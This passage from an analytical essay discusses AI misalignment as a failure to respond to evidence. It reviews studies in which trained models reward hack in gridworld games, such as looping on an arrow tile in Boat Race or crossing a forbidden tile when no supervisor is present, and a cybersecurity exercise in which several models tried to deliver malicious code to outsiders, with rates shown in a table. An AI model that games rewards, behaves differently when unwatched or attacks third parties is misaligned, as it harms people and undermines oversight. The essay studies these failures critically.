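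In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a track, but it earns visible reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth on one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that the designers want the agent to avoid, but crossing it reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score.

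Çağatan and Zhao write that training "fails to improve, and can degrade" hidden safety, but their figures don't clearly show that it made the hidden score worse. The untrained models scored near the bottom on both measures, and training widened the gap between the two scores.

The researchers blame poor exploration. The models found a rewarding strategy almost at once and never tried the safe one, so training could not reinforce it. Finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and an entropy bonus did not fix this. The study therefore shows how training can reward behaviour that designers don't want, but it is not evidence that the models stopped using their observations.

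It also contains a useful example of incompetence that looks like a perverse goal. In Island Navigation, where the visible and hidden scores are the same, the smaller models mistook the water, which ends the game, for their destination and headed for it. Training then reinforced the mistake because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering around.

The study is limited because the games are tiny, the larger models had at most three training runs per game, and the 14-billion-parameter runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor ended before they had fully converged. The prompts also left out the purpose of each game. When the researchers told a larger, separately tested model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without any training, so some of the failures reflect missing information.

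### Is this only poor robustness?

The CoinRun agent failed in situations unlike its training, and the remedy is the usual one for poor robustness, more varied training. A sceptic could say the same kind of failure explains all these systems, but such failures can differ in how dangerous they are. Koch and colleagues distinguish an agent that loses its skills in a new situation from one that keeps them and pursues something else. The first can cause accidents, while the second can do more damage the more capable it is.

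The claim that incompetence can do only limited harm overstates the contrast with misalignment, because an incompetent controller of a power station could do a great deal of harm. Still, an agent that works around obstacles to reach the wrong outcome is harder to stop than one that gets stuck. The same failure can also be both poor robustness and misalignment, since poor robustness refers to when the failure happens and misalignment to what the system does.

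The objection is weaker against the Mythos 5 result. The exercise was unusual, but the model could describe the attack as harmful in the same situation where it kept attacking.

### Will more capable models outgrow it?

A more capable model should be better at noticing evidence and working out what it implies. Koch and colleagues expect larger networks to help when the intended goal is hard to predict. But greater capability doesn't give a model a reason to use evidence that never affects its score, and it can remove limitations that had prevented the model from doing harm.

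Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
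| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail. The rate of attempts rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

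The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are the best evidence for the objection. However, these models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Even if the explanation is better training, the improvement would be the result of developers working on the problem, so it wouldn't show that the problem goes away by itself.

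### Can ignoring evidence be safer?

Sometimes designers want a system to ignore an observation. In Absent Supervisor, the safe agent avoids the forbidden tile whether or not anyone is watching. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the same aim for language models, called evaluation invariance, in which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The post quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which advises the model to "behave as if the consequences may be real".

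A model that followed this advice in AISI's exercise would have refused to attack outsiders whether they seemed real or simulated. Its actions would have depended on that evidence no more than Mythos 5's did, but they would have been safe. The fault in Mythos 5 was therefore that it both ignored the evidence and attacked by default. A system can avoid harm by responding to the evidence or by always taking the cautious action, just as a driver can avoid running red lights by stopping at every junction.

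The cautious default has a drawback, as it did for the driver who always stopped, so it works best when mistakes would do serious harm and the evidence is easy to fake or misread. Predictability helps little without a good default, since the CoinRun agent is quite predictable too.

### Doesn't every policy ignore most of its input?

The argument that ignoring evidence is an alignment failure applies only to facts that the designers want the action to depend on. Without this limit, every policy would count as misaligned, because every policy ignores some inputs. A driver ignores the colour of parked cars, for example, and a good summary leaves out most of a document.

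But this makes it easy to find misalignment in hindsight, because almost any error is a failure to respond to something. For instance, we could say that the agent with too many keys ignored the number of chests left. The claim has more substance if the designers specify the fact and the right response before they run a counterfactual swap, and check that the system can recognize the change.
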